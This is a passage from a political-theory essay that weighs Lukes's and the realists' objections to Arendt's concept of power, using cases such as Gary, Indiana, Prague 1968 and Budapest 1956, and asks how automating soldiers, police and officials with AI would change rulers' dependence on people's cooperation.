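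But even a well-informed public with a working parliament would lose control if whoever ran the software could ignore new laws and court orders, and no officials were left who could stop them by refusing to cooperate. Parliament could make this harder by giving courts the technical means to suspend an automated scheme without relying on the department that runs it.

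## Lukes's objection: power over people disappears from the definition

Habermas built on Arendt's concept of power, but Steven Lukes thought political scientists would do better without it because it leaves out how some people get others to comply. He made this objection in 1974, two years before Habermas's essay, in a short, controversial book. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reprinted the text almost unchanged and added two long chapters that correct it and make the sweeping objection more careful.

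Lukes distinguishes *power to*, the ability to do something, such as build a bridge or pass a law, from *power over*, the ability to make or keep other people compliant. In his view, Arendt wrote about *power to* as if *power over* did not exist.

### Three dimensions

With his 1974 book, Lukes joined an argument among American political scientists about who ran American cities. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven, Connecticut, by picking important decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations and counting whose proposals won. Different people won on different subjects, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city. Lukes called this the one-dimensional view because it measures power only by who wins open disputes.

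Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that some people get their way by keeping a dispute from ever reaching a decision. In Baltimore, the mayor and business leaders made certain appointments and set up task forces on poverty, which deflected the demands of black residents before they became a political threat. Counting winners and losers would not have revealed this. Lukes calls control of the agenda the second dimension of power. But Bachrach and Baratz still needed to find people with a grievance, because they thought a researcher had to presume that everyone agreed if nobody complained.

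Lukes added a third dimension, in which people secure compliance by shaping what others want or can imagine, so that no grievance arises. He later illustrated it with John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, many of whom had learned to regard their subordination as natural. (Habermas's account of ideology covers similar ground.)

Lukes also dropped the assumptions that only individuals exercise power and that they do so only on purpose. In his view, a company or a church can exercise power, even by inaction and without noticing. He still required that whoever exercises power could have acted differently and could have found out what effect they were having. Cigarette companies, for example, did not exercise power of life and death over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Lukes insists on this requirement because he thinks the point of locating power is to decide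 whom to hold responsible.

### His case against Parsons and Arendt

Lukes discussed Arendt together with Talcott Parsons, who saw power as a resource belonging to a whole society, like wealth. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read 2011) explains Parsons's comparison with banking. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank's loans pay for investments that make the economy grow. Citizens likewise trust a government and accept new obligations, which lets it do things it could not do before. Parsons's example was the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's economic role in the 1930s. Trust can also collapse, as in a bank run, and Parsons thought McCarthyism had reduced the power of the whole American political system in this way. He did not count threats without legitimacy as power.

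Lukes granted that Arendt's and Parsons's definitions were "rationally defensible" but gave two reasons for preferring his own. One was that theirs leave out what students of power have usually studied, how some people overcome or head off other people's opposition. He quoted the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had pointed out that official decisions very often serve sectional interests and that Parsons's definition stops anyone from describing this as a fact about power. Lukes thought Arendt's definition served her ideal of a republic in the same way, one in which citizens consent to common institutions and argue rationally about them.

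His other reason was that his vocabulary could express everything theirs could. When people cooperate and their interests do not conflict, he would say that they *influence* one another. He argued that this translation loses nothing Arendt says about cooperation, whereas anyone who adopts her definition can no longer describe manipulation or exploitation as an exercise of power.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Lukes's own 1974 definition of power leaves out cooperation, much as he accused Arendt's of leaving out domination. He held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. By that standard, a village whose people clean up their river together has only influence, not power.

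### Dirty air in Gary

Lukes took his main example, Gary, Indiana, from *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. US Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the company. Neighbouring East Chicago had equally dirty air and a similar population, but several steel companies operated there. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, and Gary did so only in 1962.

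According to Crenson, US Steel hardly had to do anything to cause this delay. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the subject, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, company executives nodded sympathetically and agreed that air pollution was terrible, but neither helped nor resisted. One activist later said that a fight might at least have accomplished something. The town eventually acted, largely because the federal or state government might otherwise have stepped in. Even then, US Steel influenced the rules' content while taking almost no part in the debate.

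Dahl's method would have detected no exercise of power in Gary during the silent years, because nobody made a proposal that could be defeated. To show that US Steel was exercising power, Lukes needs a reason to think the residents would otherwise have behaved differently, and an account of how the company prevented it. He assumes that people would rather not breathe poison if clean air doesn't mean losing their jobs, and he notes that East Chicago did act. To explain how US Steel prevented action in Gary, he points to the company's reputation and its silence.

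This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its law, so comparing the two towns cannot separate the party's effect from the company's. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. But most of his correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40, and the highest was 0.61. Lukes admits in a note that they support Crenson's hypotheses only weakly. Crenson pointed out that clean air benefits everyone a little and costs industry a lot, so industry has more reason to resist than anyone else has to campaign. That would slow action anywhere, but it does not explain why Gary took thirteen years longer than its neighbour.

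### What Arendt could say about Gary

Arendt could describe much of this. She would probably compare the residents to the students who let a few others break up their lecture, since both groups left their power unused. Unlike the residents, US Steel's managers were acting in concert. When the activists began to meet, they created a little power in Arendt's sense, but they struggled because too few people joined them.

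Arendt has more trouble describing the company's hold on the town. It was not violence, because nobody used implements against anyone. It was not authority as she defined it, because a steelworker could keep quiet about the smoke without respecting the company. If he was only afraid for his wages, his silence was not much like support either. Her nearest term is "force", as in the force of circumstances, and living in a town with one big employer is a circumstance. But nobody is responsible for a circumstance, whereas US Steel's executives could have publicly supported a clean-air law at any time. Lukes's concept directs attention to people who could have changed the situation and did not.

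Lukes is therefore right that Arendt's vocabulary leaves something out, though less than he claimed. She wrote at length about conflict, including revolutions, strikes and tyranny. But she lacks a good term for when an organized group gets other people to comply without using weapons or winning their agreement.

### What Lukes took back

By 2005 Lukes considered his own definition "entirely unsatisfactory", partly because it confused power with the exercise of power. Power is a capacity that someone can have without ever using. A judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, even on a day when the court is empty. Lukes also warned against confusing power with the resources that people use to exercise it. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, but could not get the results it wanted. Arendt had drawn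 the same lesson from Vietnam.

Lukes also conceded that power over people need not harm them. A teacher has power over her pupils and may use it to make them more capable. An orchestra cannot play together unless the musicians follow the conductor. He agreed with Amy Allen, the critic of Habermas's later theory, that power over others is broader than domination. He now used the word "domination" only for power that stops people from living, in Spinoza's phrase, as their "own nature and judgment dictate".

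Lukes's most important concession was that "power over" is only one kind of "power to", because getting others to comply is one ability among many. He had called his book *Power*, but it was about how the powerful get people to comply with domination. He admitted that it was an exaggeration to call this the central meaning of power.

These concessions considerably weaken Lukes's objection to Arendt. If power over people is only a part of power, a theorist who studies another part has not made a mistake. Under the 2005 definition, people who act in concert also have power, because they can bring about significant effects. Lukes can still object that Arendt treated acting in concert as the whole of power, since she thought that theorists who identified power with command had misunderstood it.

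### Who decides what people's interests are?

Lukes can say that US Steel or a Victorian husband shaped people's wants against their interests only if he knows what those people's interests are apart from what they want. Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, complained that researchers who assign "real" interests to a class can dismiss any member who disagrees with them as suffering from false consciousness.

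In 1974 Lukes answered that the people concerned should decide. Their real interests are what they would choose if they were relatively free from the power in question. Researchers can look for evidence of this in how people behave when that power weakens. Lukes suggested looking at the Czechs in 1968, when their government relaxed its control, and at the Untouchables in India, who had converted in large numbers to religions that promised equality. In 1956 many followed their leader B. R. Ambedkar into Buddhism. The conversions are good evidence that many people at the bottom of the caste system did not accept it, although it had seemed to be a hierarchy that everyone in it accepted.

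Critics replied that an outside observer still has to judge when people are free enough for their choices to count. People who escape one influence may have come under another, such as that of a persuasive preacher who converted them. It is also doubtful whether someone who had grown up under completely different arrangements would be the same person with the same interests.

A person's interests can also conflict. A steelworker in Gary had an interest in both clean air and his wages. Lukes later suggested that the worker's real interest lay in having both, which would have required pollution controls across the United States so that no town put itself at a disadvantage by acting. If so, a worker who saw no prospect of national controls may have understood his position and kept quiet without anyone shaping his wants.

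Lukes ended up with the more modest view that what counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, and that the researcher must defend the choice. He also reinterpreted false consciousness as the result of a power to mislead people, through censorship and disinformation but also by making arrangements seem natural when they could be different. This position is easier to defend than a claim to know what everyone truly wants. It also means that two researchers can agree on every fact about a town and still disagree about whether anyone dominates it. Lukes accepts this because he thinks disputes about where power lies are partly moral and political.

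Arendt does not have this problem, because an observer can usually tell whether people are acting together without knowing what would be good for them. But the problem mainly affects Lukes's third dimension. The activists in Gary knew that they wanted cleaner air, so a researcher needs no theory of real interests to show that the company's silence kept their demand off the agenda.

### Masters and slaves

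Arendt's defenders can reply that she did explain how some people dominate others. In *On Violence* she attributed the rule of slave masters, who were always outnumbered, to "the organized solidarity of the masters" rather than to superior means of coercion as such. In a note she cited the Greek writer Xenophon, who thought the great merit of the city was that its citizens acted as one another's bodyguards against slaves. A master of fifty slaves would be in constant danger if he had no neighbours to come to his aid.

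Arendt's theory still covers power over people. She calls it domination and explains it by the power, in her sense, that the dominators have among themselves. Lukes quotes her remark about the masters as an example of what her definitions allow her to say, but he does not consider how it answers part of his objection.

Arendt's explanation is a good one, and if it is right, we would expect masters to fear quarrels among themselves and to stop slaves from meeting. But it explains how masters could defeat a revolt better than it explains why slaves usually didn't start one. Part of the reason must be that slaves, like the residents of Gary, anticipated a reaction, because they knew the masters' neighbours would come. That expectation is part of the relation between masters and slaves, while Arendt's definition of power describes only the relation among the masters.

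Allen has terms for both relations. In *The Power of Feminist Theory* (1999), she adds *power with*, a group's ability to act together for shared ends, an idea she takes largely from Arendt. Suppose ten farmers dig a canal that none of them could have dug alone. They have *power with* one another while they dig. The finished canal gives each farmer the *power to* water a dry field. If one of them later gets control of the sluice gate, he has *power over* the other nine.

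The three are easy to distinguish in this example, but they often depend on one another. The slaveholders' power with one another gave them power over their slaves, which in turn gave them the power to run large estates. Much of what people can do in society depends on others going along with it, willingly or not. A theory therefore has to cover both power with and power over to explain how some groups use their power with one another and where power over others often comes from.

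### Can everyone gain power at once?

Power is zero-sum if nobody can gain it without someone else losing it, and variable-sum if everyone can gain or lose it together. The farmers all gained power when they dug the canal. When one of them took over the sluice gate, he gained power and the others lost it. If they had fought over the gate and broken the banks, all ten would have lost power.

Read argues that Lukes's original definition practically made power zero-sum, since it assumed that the people in any power relation had opposed interests. He thinks this defeated Lukes's own purpose, because oppressed people who want to change their situation need power over their oppressors and, to some extent, over one another as they organize. If power always harms the people subject to it, the oppressed can only replace one set of dominators with another. Read suspects that Lukes changed the definition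 because he came to see this.

Read argues that Arendt makes the opposite mistake from theorists who treat power as zero-sum. They admit that politics mixes conflict with cooperation but reserve the word "power" for the conflict, while she reserves it for the cooperation. She said that the Vietnamese guerrillas were powerful because they were well organized, but Read points out that they also used violence very effectively. He is less fair when he says that power in her sense is either present or absent, because she thought a government's power varied with the number of its supporters.

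Read also thinks that Lukes's criticism of Arendt "partly misses the mark", because the power that citizens create in public is one of the things theorists have always studied. He wants a theory that covers both this kind of power and the hidden and unequal kinds that interest Lukes. He finds a promising start in the sociologist Mark Haugaard's work on elections. The winners of an election gain power over the losers for a few years, but the losers accept the result because the rules let them try again. Both sides can do more than they could if every defeat were permanent. This benefit shrinks or disappears if the same side always loses.

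Read criticizes Parsons for explaining how a society's power grows but not who gets it, and this is the part of Read's argument that bears most on AI. He compares Parsons to an economist who can measure a country's total output but has nothing to say about a typical household's income. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to explain how the first states arose around 3000 BC. Mann thought these states were far more powerful than anything before them, but most people in them had been trapped into joining and could no longer leave. A society can therefore become more powerful while most of its members lose power.

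### Power over people who are no longer needed

Lukes would reject the dissolution argument's definition premise, that power exists only where people act in concert. Suppose a president has automated the army, the police and the tax office. Lukes would say that the president can still make people comply, and can now do so even when no official agrees.

In 2005 Lukes proposed judging people's power partly by the range of circumstances in which they can get their way. A president who can clear a public square only when the police are willing has less power than one who can clear it even when they refuse. Since power is a capacity, a president whose police are automated has gained some even if nobody ever gives the order to clear the square.

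The officers whom the machines replaced have lost power over the president. They could have had that power without doing anything, as US Steel did in Gary, because a president who expects the police to refuse an order may never give it.

Two qualifications follow from Lukes's own account. In his later chapters, he separates power over people from physical force, because power over people requires their compliance. A protester whom a robot carries out of the square has not complied, whereas her neighbour who stays at home for fear of the robot has. Arendt's man with the push button would therefore have power only over the people who feared they might be next, not over those he had already killed. Lukes would still say that the man had power in the broadest sense, since he could affect people's interests about as much as anyone can.

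Automation can also reduce one group's power over another. US Steel's power over Gary's residents came largely from the jobs it provided. If robots had made the steel in 1950, the company would not have needed the residents, but they would have had less to lose by complaining about the smoke. US Steel would have kept its power over them only if they needed something else from it, such as the taxes that paid for their schools. So AI increases its owners' power over other people most clearly when those people still depend on the owners after the owners have stopped depending on them. Someone who has lost her job to AI and lives on payments from an automated state is in that position.

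AI could also strengthen Lukes's second and third dimensions of power, because it can affect which subjects people discuss and what they believe about them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, businesses and the people. It argues that AI's power is now most obvious in selecting what counts as fact and shaping how people interpret it, and that this can extend to setting the agenda and choosing the evidence in policy-making.

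Lukes would ask who has this power, because he attributes power only to agents who could have acted otherwise. If a company's model keeps a problem from reaching a minister, the company may have exercised power without intending to, provided that someone there could have found out and changed the model. If nobody could have done so, and the model is not an agent in Lukes's sense, then on his account nobody exercised power over the minister. Lukes borrows the word "fate" from C. Wright Mills for outcomes that no identifiable group could have foreseen or controlled. Arendt would probably have called such a case rule by Nobody. It is the nearest Lukes comes to allowing that AI could dissolve power, and the reason would be that nobody could have acted differently.

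### How much of the dispute is about a word?

Part of the dispute is verbal. Suppose a ruler commands a robot army and nobody supports him. Arendt would say he has no power, meaning that nobody is acting in concert with him. Lukes would say he has a great deal, meaning that he can make people comply. Both statements can be true. So even if AI dissolves power in Arendt's sense, the people he rules may be more helpless than before.

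The choice of word still affects what people look for. Lukes worries that if we don't call US Steel's position power, we won't ask what its executives could have done. Arendt worried that people who equate power with command will forget that they can act together. Both worries are reasonable, and writers can address them by saying which kind of power they mean.

The remaining disagreement is about facts. One question is whether more residents of Gary would have demanded clean air if US Steel had been weaker. This is hard to find out, and no definition can settle it. The same is true of the larger question of whether anyone can keep power over others for long without having power with somebody. Arendt thought that even slaveholders could not. Lukes does not say, and his definition would fit a ruler who had no helpers at all. Slavery is good evidence for Arendt's view, but it comes from a time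 when only people could serve as guards.

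## The realist objection: rule rests on coercion and conflict

Lukes objected that Arendt's definition leaves out the power some people have over others. Realists add that she misunderstood how rulers get this power. They think governments rule because they can force people to obey, and that people who disagree about almost everything can live together only where somebody has that ability. Arendt, by contrast, thought weapons are useless to a government that nobody supports.

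### What the realists hold

Realists hold different ideas of power. Sociologists of the state who follow Weber start from his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, which defines a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Arendt noticed that Weber also quoted, and agreed with, Leon Trotsky's remark that every state rests on violence. Charles Tilly went further in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), where he compared European state-builders to racketeers who charge people for protection against dangers they have created themselves. But these sociologists do not think violence is enough to run a state. Weber included "legitimate" in his definition, and later in the lecture he asks why people obey.

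Theorists of international relations study states that have no government above them. Read cites two, Robert Gilpin and John Mearsheimer, who treat power between states as zero-sum. For Mearsheimer, power consists of material assets, above all an army and the wealth and population to sustain one. Hans Morgenthau, who did most to establish realism in American universities, instead described political power in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) as a psychological relation in which some people control the minds and actions of others. He distinguished it from physical violence and thought that a government that actually resorts to violence has given up political power for military power. This is close to Arendt's view, although she would not have called control over other people's minds power.

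The philosophers Raymond Geuss and Bernard Williams object to theories that work out moral principles first and then apply them to politics. In *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008), Geuss recommends Lenin's question "Who whom?", which he expands into who does what to whom for whose benefit. Arendt thought that asking a nearly identical question had led political theorists astray. But Geuss does not reduce power to coercion. He warns against treating it as one uniform thing, because overpowering someone physically and persuading them take different abilities. In the essay *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory* (2005), Williams starts from what he calls the first political question, taken from Hobbes, of how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation.

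None of these writers is known mainly for criticizing Arendt. Williams and Geuss argued mainly against moral theories like John Rawls's, and Mearsheimer against liberal accounts of world politics. Morgenthau was Arendt's friend. Most criticism of Arendt by name comes from scholars who do not simply side with the realists, such as Read, Keith Breen and Torsten Menge.

Jeffrey Isaac's *Beyond the Three Faces of Power: A Realist Critique* makes a different argument, based on realism about science. Isaac holds that lasting social relations, such as the one between teacher and pupil, give people real powers, even when nobody can observe those powers at work. *Philosophy in International Relations* (2007) distinguishes this scientific realism from political realism, and a person can hold either without the other.

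Readers have drawn from the political realists an objection with three premises: people cannot agree on much until somebody has established order, coercion secures that order, and much of what then looks like consent is really fear, habit or the lack of an alternative. If all this is true, a concept of power built on consent describes an ideal and not how people are actually ruled.

### Order before agreement

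The premise that order comes first is appealing because people cannot debate their town's constitution while a militia is shelling the town hall. Arendt accepted something similar about relations between states. Early in *On Violence*, she quoted Hobbes's line that "Covenants, without the sword, are but words" and asked whether he had not been right. She thought war would remain the last resort for settling disputes between states as long as they claimed unlimited sovereignty.

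Arendt disagreed that rule within a country rests on coercion, and pointed to the American colonists who had bound themselves by mutual promises. A realist could answer that those colonists already had the order they needed, and that other people suffered for it. Menge (2019), in *Violence and the materiality of power*, notes that Arendt acknowledged that slavery had helped make the American founding possible.

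Hobbes's theory also contains a reply to the premise. Menge points out that in Hobbes's state of nature a man may rob his neighbour once but cannot stay dominant, because others can always combine against him. A sovereign can stay dominant only because most people refrain from challenging him and some help him enforce his orders. Menge makes the same point about an ordinary robber. A gunman who gets a wallet only because nobody happened to come round the corner was lucky. A gunman has power over his victims only if other people back him, tolerate him or are unlikely to interfere.

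People who impose order by force must therefore already cooperate with one another. A weaker form of the realist premise still holds, because they do not have to cooperate with everyone else. The militia's members must agree among themselves before they can stop the fighting, but they do not need the town's agreement.

### What coercion contributes

Realists say that coercion secures order, and Arendt partly agreed. She thought governments need violence as a last resort against criminals and rebels. She also quoted the sociologist Robert MacIver, who held that no state exists without overwhelming force but that using force does not make a state. According to Menge's summary, the philosopher John Searle similarly thinks that people's acceptance of political institutions does not usually rest on violence, but that it can continue only while the police and army remain a standing threat.

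Taxes show how both could be true. Most people in a country may pay because they think the tax is fair. If the government stopped pursuing evaders, honest taxpayers would see their neighbours evading the tax, and after a few years many would stop paying too. Their willingness to pay depended on the threat of enforcement, even though the threat was never their reason for paying. But the government could not pursue anyone if the tax inspectors stopped coming to work. So the government needs both coercion and support, and this alone does not make either primary. That counts against the realists, but also against Arendt, who inferred that power predominates from the fact that violence depends on it.

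Menge thinks Arendt showed that violence needs backing from other people, but never proved her stronger claim that violence cannot create power, since violence might help to produce more of that backing. According to Menge, Arendt moves without argument from concentration camps, where violence silences everyone, to the conclusion that violence is marginal in politics generally.

Menge's own account starts with an observation by the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour that baboons have ranks and alliances but must re-establish them whenever they meet. People can fix such relations in place with walls, uniforms and written contracts. Suppose an army divides a city with a wall and then withdraws. The families on each side will go to different schools and join different unions, and thirty years later they will find it much easier to organize among themselves than across the wall. The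 army's violence helped to determine who would act in concert with whom, although it did not make anyone do so.

Fighting can also bring people together more directly. Frazer and Hutchings (2008), in *On politics and violence*, compare Arendt with Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anti-colonial revolt, who considered violence both a necessary means of political action and an organic force. Arendt thought it a serious error to regard violence as natural. But she conceded to Fanon that people who fight side by side form a very strong bond, adding only that it does not last. Sometimes the bond does seem to last. Algeria's National Liberation Front fought France from 1954 to 1962 and then governed as the only legal party until 1989. Arendt could attribute that to the shared cause rather than the fighting, though the two are hard to separate in a war of independence.

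### Fear, habit and the lack of alternatives

The realists' best evidence against Arendt is people who obey without agreeing. In discussing revolutions, she wrote that civil obedience "is but the outward manifestation of support and consent". Weber was more cautious in his lecture, where he listed the grounds on which people accept a ruler as legitimate but added that in practice they obey largely out of fear and hope.

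The Czech playwright Václav Havel described such a person in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). A greengrocer puts a sign in his shop window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!", though he does not care about its message. He displays it because head office sent it with the vegetables, he has displayed one for years, the other shops do the same, and refusing could get him into trouble. Fear, habit and the lack of an alternative all influence him, and even he might not be able to say which matters most.

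Havel thought the greengrocer still mattered to the regime. Each sign helps show everyone else what the government expects, so people who believe none of it keep the system going for one another. On this account, the regime needs the greengrocer's compliance but not his agreement. The sociologist Michael Mann explained in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) that such people rarely rebel because they lack an organization of their own, while their rulers have one. Arendt had explained the rule of slave masters in much the same way.

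This creates a dilemma for Arendt. If the greengrocer's compliance counts as support, then nearly every government that survives has support, and we learn little from the claim that governments depend on it. If it does not count, the Czechoslovak government of the 1970s had little power in her sense and still ruled for two decades. Her text favours the second answer, since she wrote that "utterly impotent regimes" can last a long time because nobody tests them or because they are lucky enough to avoid losing a war.

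That is a large concession. If a government can collect taxes, run schools and punish dissidents for twenty years while impotent in Arendt's sense, then it can govern without power in her sense, though it needs that power to survive a serious challenge.

### Prague, 1968

Arendt's hardest case was the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which she used as an example of violence and power meeting in their pure states. On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet and allied troops entered the country to end the reforms of its communist leader, Alexander Dubček. Citizens argued with the tank crews, took down street signs so that the invaders would get lost, and kept radio stations on the air by moving them from place to place.

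The first week went much as Arendt's theory would predict. The troops quickly took control of the streets, but the Soviet leaders could not find enough Czechoslovak politicians willing to form a new government. They had to take Dubček to Moscow, pressure him and his colleagues into accepting the troops' presence, and send him home to govern. The invaders thus used the support that Dubček still had.

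The following years support the realists better. Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček in April 1969, and the party expelled hundreds of thousands of members. Teachers and engineers who refused to endorse the invasion lost their jobs, and their children could lose the chance to go to university. These punishments took far less violence than the invasion, and persuaded few people that the invasion was right. Havel's greengrocer lived under this government, which lasted until 1989.

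The confrontation was pure for about a week. After that, the government got its way mostly by threatening people's careers. Such threats fit poorly into Arendt's vocabulary because they are neither support nor the use of implements to compel people.

### Gandhi's opponents

Arendt admitted that Gandhi's methods worked against Britain but would have failed against Stalin or Hitler. A realist will say that this concedes the argument, because if the outcome depended on how much force the ruler was prepared to use, the ruler's decision mattered more than the resisters' power.

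Arendt answers that British restraint also had a political cause. Britain could have held India only by massacre, and she argued that rule by violence abroad would eventually have changed how Britain itself was governed. If she is right, Gandhi's followers benefited because the British government needed the support of people at home who would have objected to a massacre. Stalin did not need the support of anyone who would have objected strongly enough to stop him. On this reading, nonviolent resistance works when the ruler depends on people who may object to crushing it, whether or not those people are the resisters.

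But Arendt overstated Britain's restraint. British troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar in 1919, and the government of India later jailed tens of thousands of Gandhi's followers. She also credited France with restraint in Algeria, where the French army fought for more than seven years and routinely tortured prisoners.

Arendt knew of a case that counts against her pessimism. Bernstein notes in *Violence* that *Eichmann in Jerusalem* recommends the story of wartime Denmark to all students of political science. In 1943 the Danes refused to help the Nazis deport Danish Jews, whom they warned to hide and took by fishing boat to Sweden. Arendt believed that German officials stationed in Denmark had lost their resolve when they met open resistance. It helped that Sweden was neutral and a short boat trip away, and the Danes did not end the occupation. But the Nazis still needed officials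 to carry out their orders, and those officials' attitudes could change.

### What the victor loses

Arendt insisted that whoever wins a clash by violence loses power as a result. By her definition, soldiers who force a printer in Prague to print their newspaper gain no power, even if he prints it well.

But failing to gain power is different from losing it. Whether the Soviet government lost supporters by invading is a question of fact, and it clearly lost some. The Italian and French communist parties criticized the invasion, and many Czechoslovaks who had regarded the Soviet Union as an ally stopped doing so.

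Arendt also predicted that violence used abroad would return home, especially in countries with constitutional government. Her example was Berkeley, where National Guardsmen stopped people from fleeing an area where the authorities had released gas, including a type the army used in Vietnam. The example shows that methods of violence can spread from a war to a university campus, but not how much support the American government lost as a result.

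Her prediction is hard to test because she also treated violence as a symptom of declining power, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* explains. She read the invasion as evidence that Soviet power had already shrunk. If sending tanks proves that a government has lost power, every use of tanks will seem to confirm that violence and loss of power go together. A regime's survival cannot refute her either, given what she says about impotent regimes.

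The events of 1989 do not settle the matter either. The Czechoslovak government gave way within weeks once large crowds gathered, as Arendt would expect of a regime that had lost its power long before. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene again, so a realist can say that the government fell because it no longer had Soviet force behind it.

To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure support separately from both violence and survival. They could count, for example, how many officials resign or soldiers desert after a crackdown. Statistical studies of resistance campaigns have since tried something like this.

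### Breen's critique and Bernstein's defence

Breen's *Violence and Power* (2007) argues that Arendt's answer to realism succeeds only because she redefines politics. Weber and his followers had put domination at the centre of politics, whereas Arendt treated politics as a kind of friendship among citizens and excluded violence from it. Breen thinks her picture reverses the realist one and is just as one-sided. He concludes that people cannot keep a politics of friendship separate from one of hostility and coercion, not that the realists were right.

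When armed police protect a protest march from a hostile mob, the marchers act in concert, but they can do so only because the police are there. Arendt once described violence as standing "outside the walls of the city" to guard them. But deciding which marches to protect is part of politics, and can be the most political decision of the day.

Bernstein replies that Arendt separated power from violence on purpose. When her friend Karl Jaspers accused her of exaggerating, she answered in 1952 that "It's the nature of thought to exaggerate" and described her exaggerations as products of dissection. Bernstein thinks this exaggeration makes the distinction useful, because someone who sees power as a milder form of violence may overlook what people can do when they begin acting together. Arendt also recognized that they might need weapons. In 1941 she called for a Jewish army to fight Hitler,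 and thought that forming one would be the beginning of a Jewish politics.

Bernstein's strongest evidence is a forecast Arendt made after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. She wrote that the danger signs pointed to "a sudden and dramatic collapse of the whole regime" rather than gradual normalization. She had seen Hungarians form councils within days, without a party to organize them. Communist governments did collapse suddenly in 1989, and Adam Michnik, a leader of the Polish opposition, had read her books in prison.

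The forecast was impressive, and someone who looked only at military strength would probably not have made it. It supports Arendt's account of how regimes fall. Bernstein concedes that Arendt never worked out how the freedom people experience in such moments could last in everyday politics. Breen's complaint is about ordinary years, when citizens and police both help keep a government in power. Deliberate exaggeration may help readers notice the citizens' role, but it cannot show that citizens matter more than police.

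### Williams on legitimacy

Williams accepted the realist starting point but did not think that successful coercion makes a government legitimate. A state exists to stop people from terrorizing one another, so a group that restores order by terrorizing everyone else has become part of the problem. A government must be able to explain to the people it rules how its rule differs from what it replaced, and the fact that it won does not explain this. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

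Williams's example was the Helots, whom the Spartans forced to work the land. The Spartans made no attempt to justify this to them and formally declared war on them every year. He thought the Helots were in effect enemies inside the country, and that the Spartans' relation to them was not political.

Williams also addressed some of the compliance that troubled the realists. He argued that people's acceptance of a government does not count in its favour if the government's coercive power produced that acceptance. This principle would discount a citizen's praise for the regime if he gives it because the regime's schools and police have left him unable to imagine anything else. It resembles Habermas's concern about convictions formed under structural violence.

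Williams and Arendt agree that force cannot make rule legitimate. Arendt traced legitimacy to the founding of a political community, whereas Williams asked only that the government secure order and offer a justification that makes sense to the people living under it. A medieval king could have met Williams's demand in his own time even if his subjects had never acted in concert.

### Machine enforcement

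If power is measured by the capacity to coerce, the definition premise of the dissolution argument is false, and machines that enforce orders would concentrate power in whoever commands them. Such machines would also weaken the best reply to the realists, which is that people who coerce others must first cooperate among themselves. One person could use the machines to coerce others without anyone's backing and without depending on luck.

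Not all realists would describe the change this way. Morgenthau would look at its effect on people's minds, so a ruler's machines would add to his political power by frightening people, but not by dragging them off the street. Weber would agree that the ruler's *Macht* had grown, but could still ask whether anyone regards the machines' force as legitimate. Geuss would ask who commands the machines and who benefits, which he could find out without settling on a definition of power.

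In Williams's terms, machine enforcement could secure order, but the demand for a justification would remain. Rulers might lose a practical reason to meet it. Past rulers had to justify themselves at least to their own soldiers and officials, and some of those justifications reached everyone else. A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with machines that work without any justification could treat the whole population as the Spartans treated the Helots, without even needing its labour.

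An automated state might also try to meet the demand. Suppose it keeps people safe and explains its rules, people can check the explanations against independent sources, and nearly everyone accepts the state although they hardly ever meet. Williams could regard that state as legitimate, but Arendt would find very little power in it because its citizens would have stopped doing anything together.

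## How far rulers depend on cooperation, and what automation changes

Arendt and most of her realist critics agree that a ruler who governs by force needs other people to apply it, but they disagree about how many. According to the dependence premise, rulers can get things done only through the cooperation of many people. These might be the soldiers, police and officials who carry out orders, or the much larger population that works, pays taxes and mostly doesn't protest. The evidence that rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials is considerably stronger than the evidence that they depend on everyone else.

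### Budapest in 1956

Arendt used the Hungarian revolution to show how fast a government can lose its forces. On 23 October 1956 a crowd gathered outside the radio building in Budapest to have student demands read on air, and the secret police inside opened fire. Hungarian soldiers sent as reinforcements handed over their weapons or joined the crowd, and workers brought more guns from the arms factories. In *On Violence*, Arendt wrote that the arms had changed hands "within a few hours".

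Arendt concluded that rebels do not bring a government down by arming themselves, because they can get hold of arms only after its soldiers stop obeying. An armed uprising often happens when it is no longer needed, or never happens at all.

Budapest fits this account until the end of October. But a regime that loses the cooperation of its own people can sometimes rely on the cooperation of foreigners. Soviet troops returned in force on 4 November and crushed the revolution within about a week. They had no friends in the crowd, and the Soviet government, which paid them, did not need Hungarian taxes.

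### What the data on campaigns show

Famous revolutions are a poor sample because people remember the ones that worked. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth tried to compare all major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that set out to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or form a separate state, and found 323. Campaigns that relied mainly on strikes, boycotts, protests and other nonviolent methods succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had visibly contributed to the result.

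Their findings about soldiers and police bear most directly on the dependence premise. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when a government's forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when individuals deserted. Among nonviolent campaigns, a defection multiplied the odds of success rather than failure by about 46. An estimate that large from 94 campaigns is bound to be rough, but the true effect is unlikely to be small. Among violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because well-armed rebels can beat an army that stays loyal.

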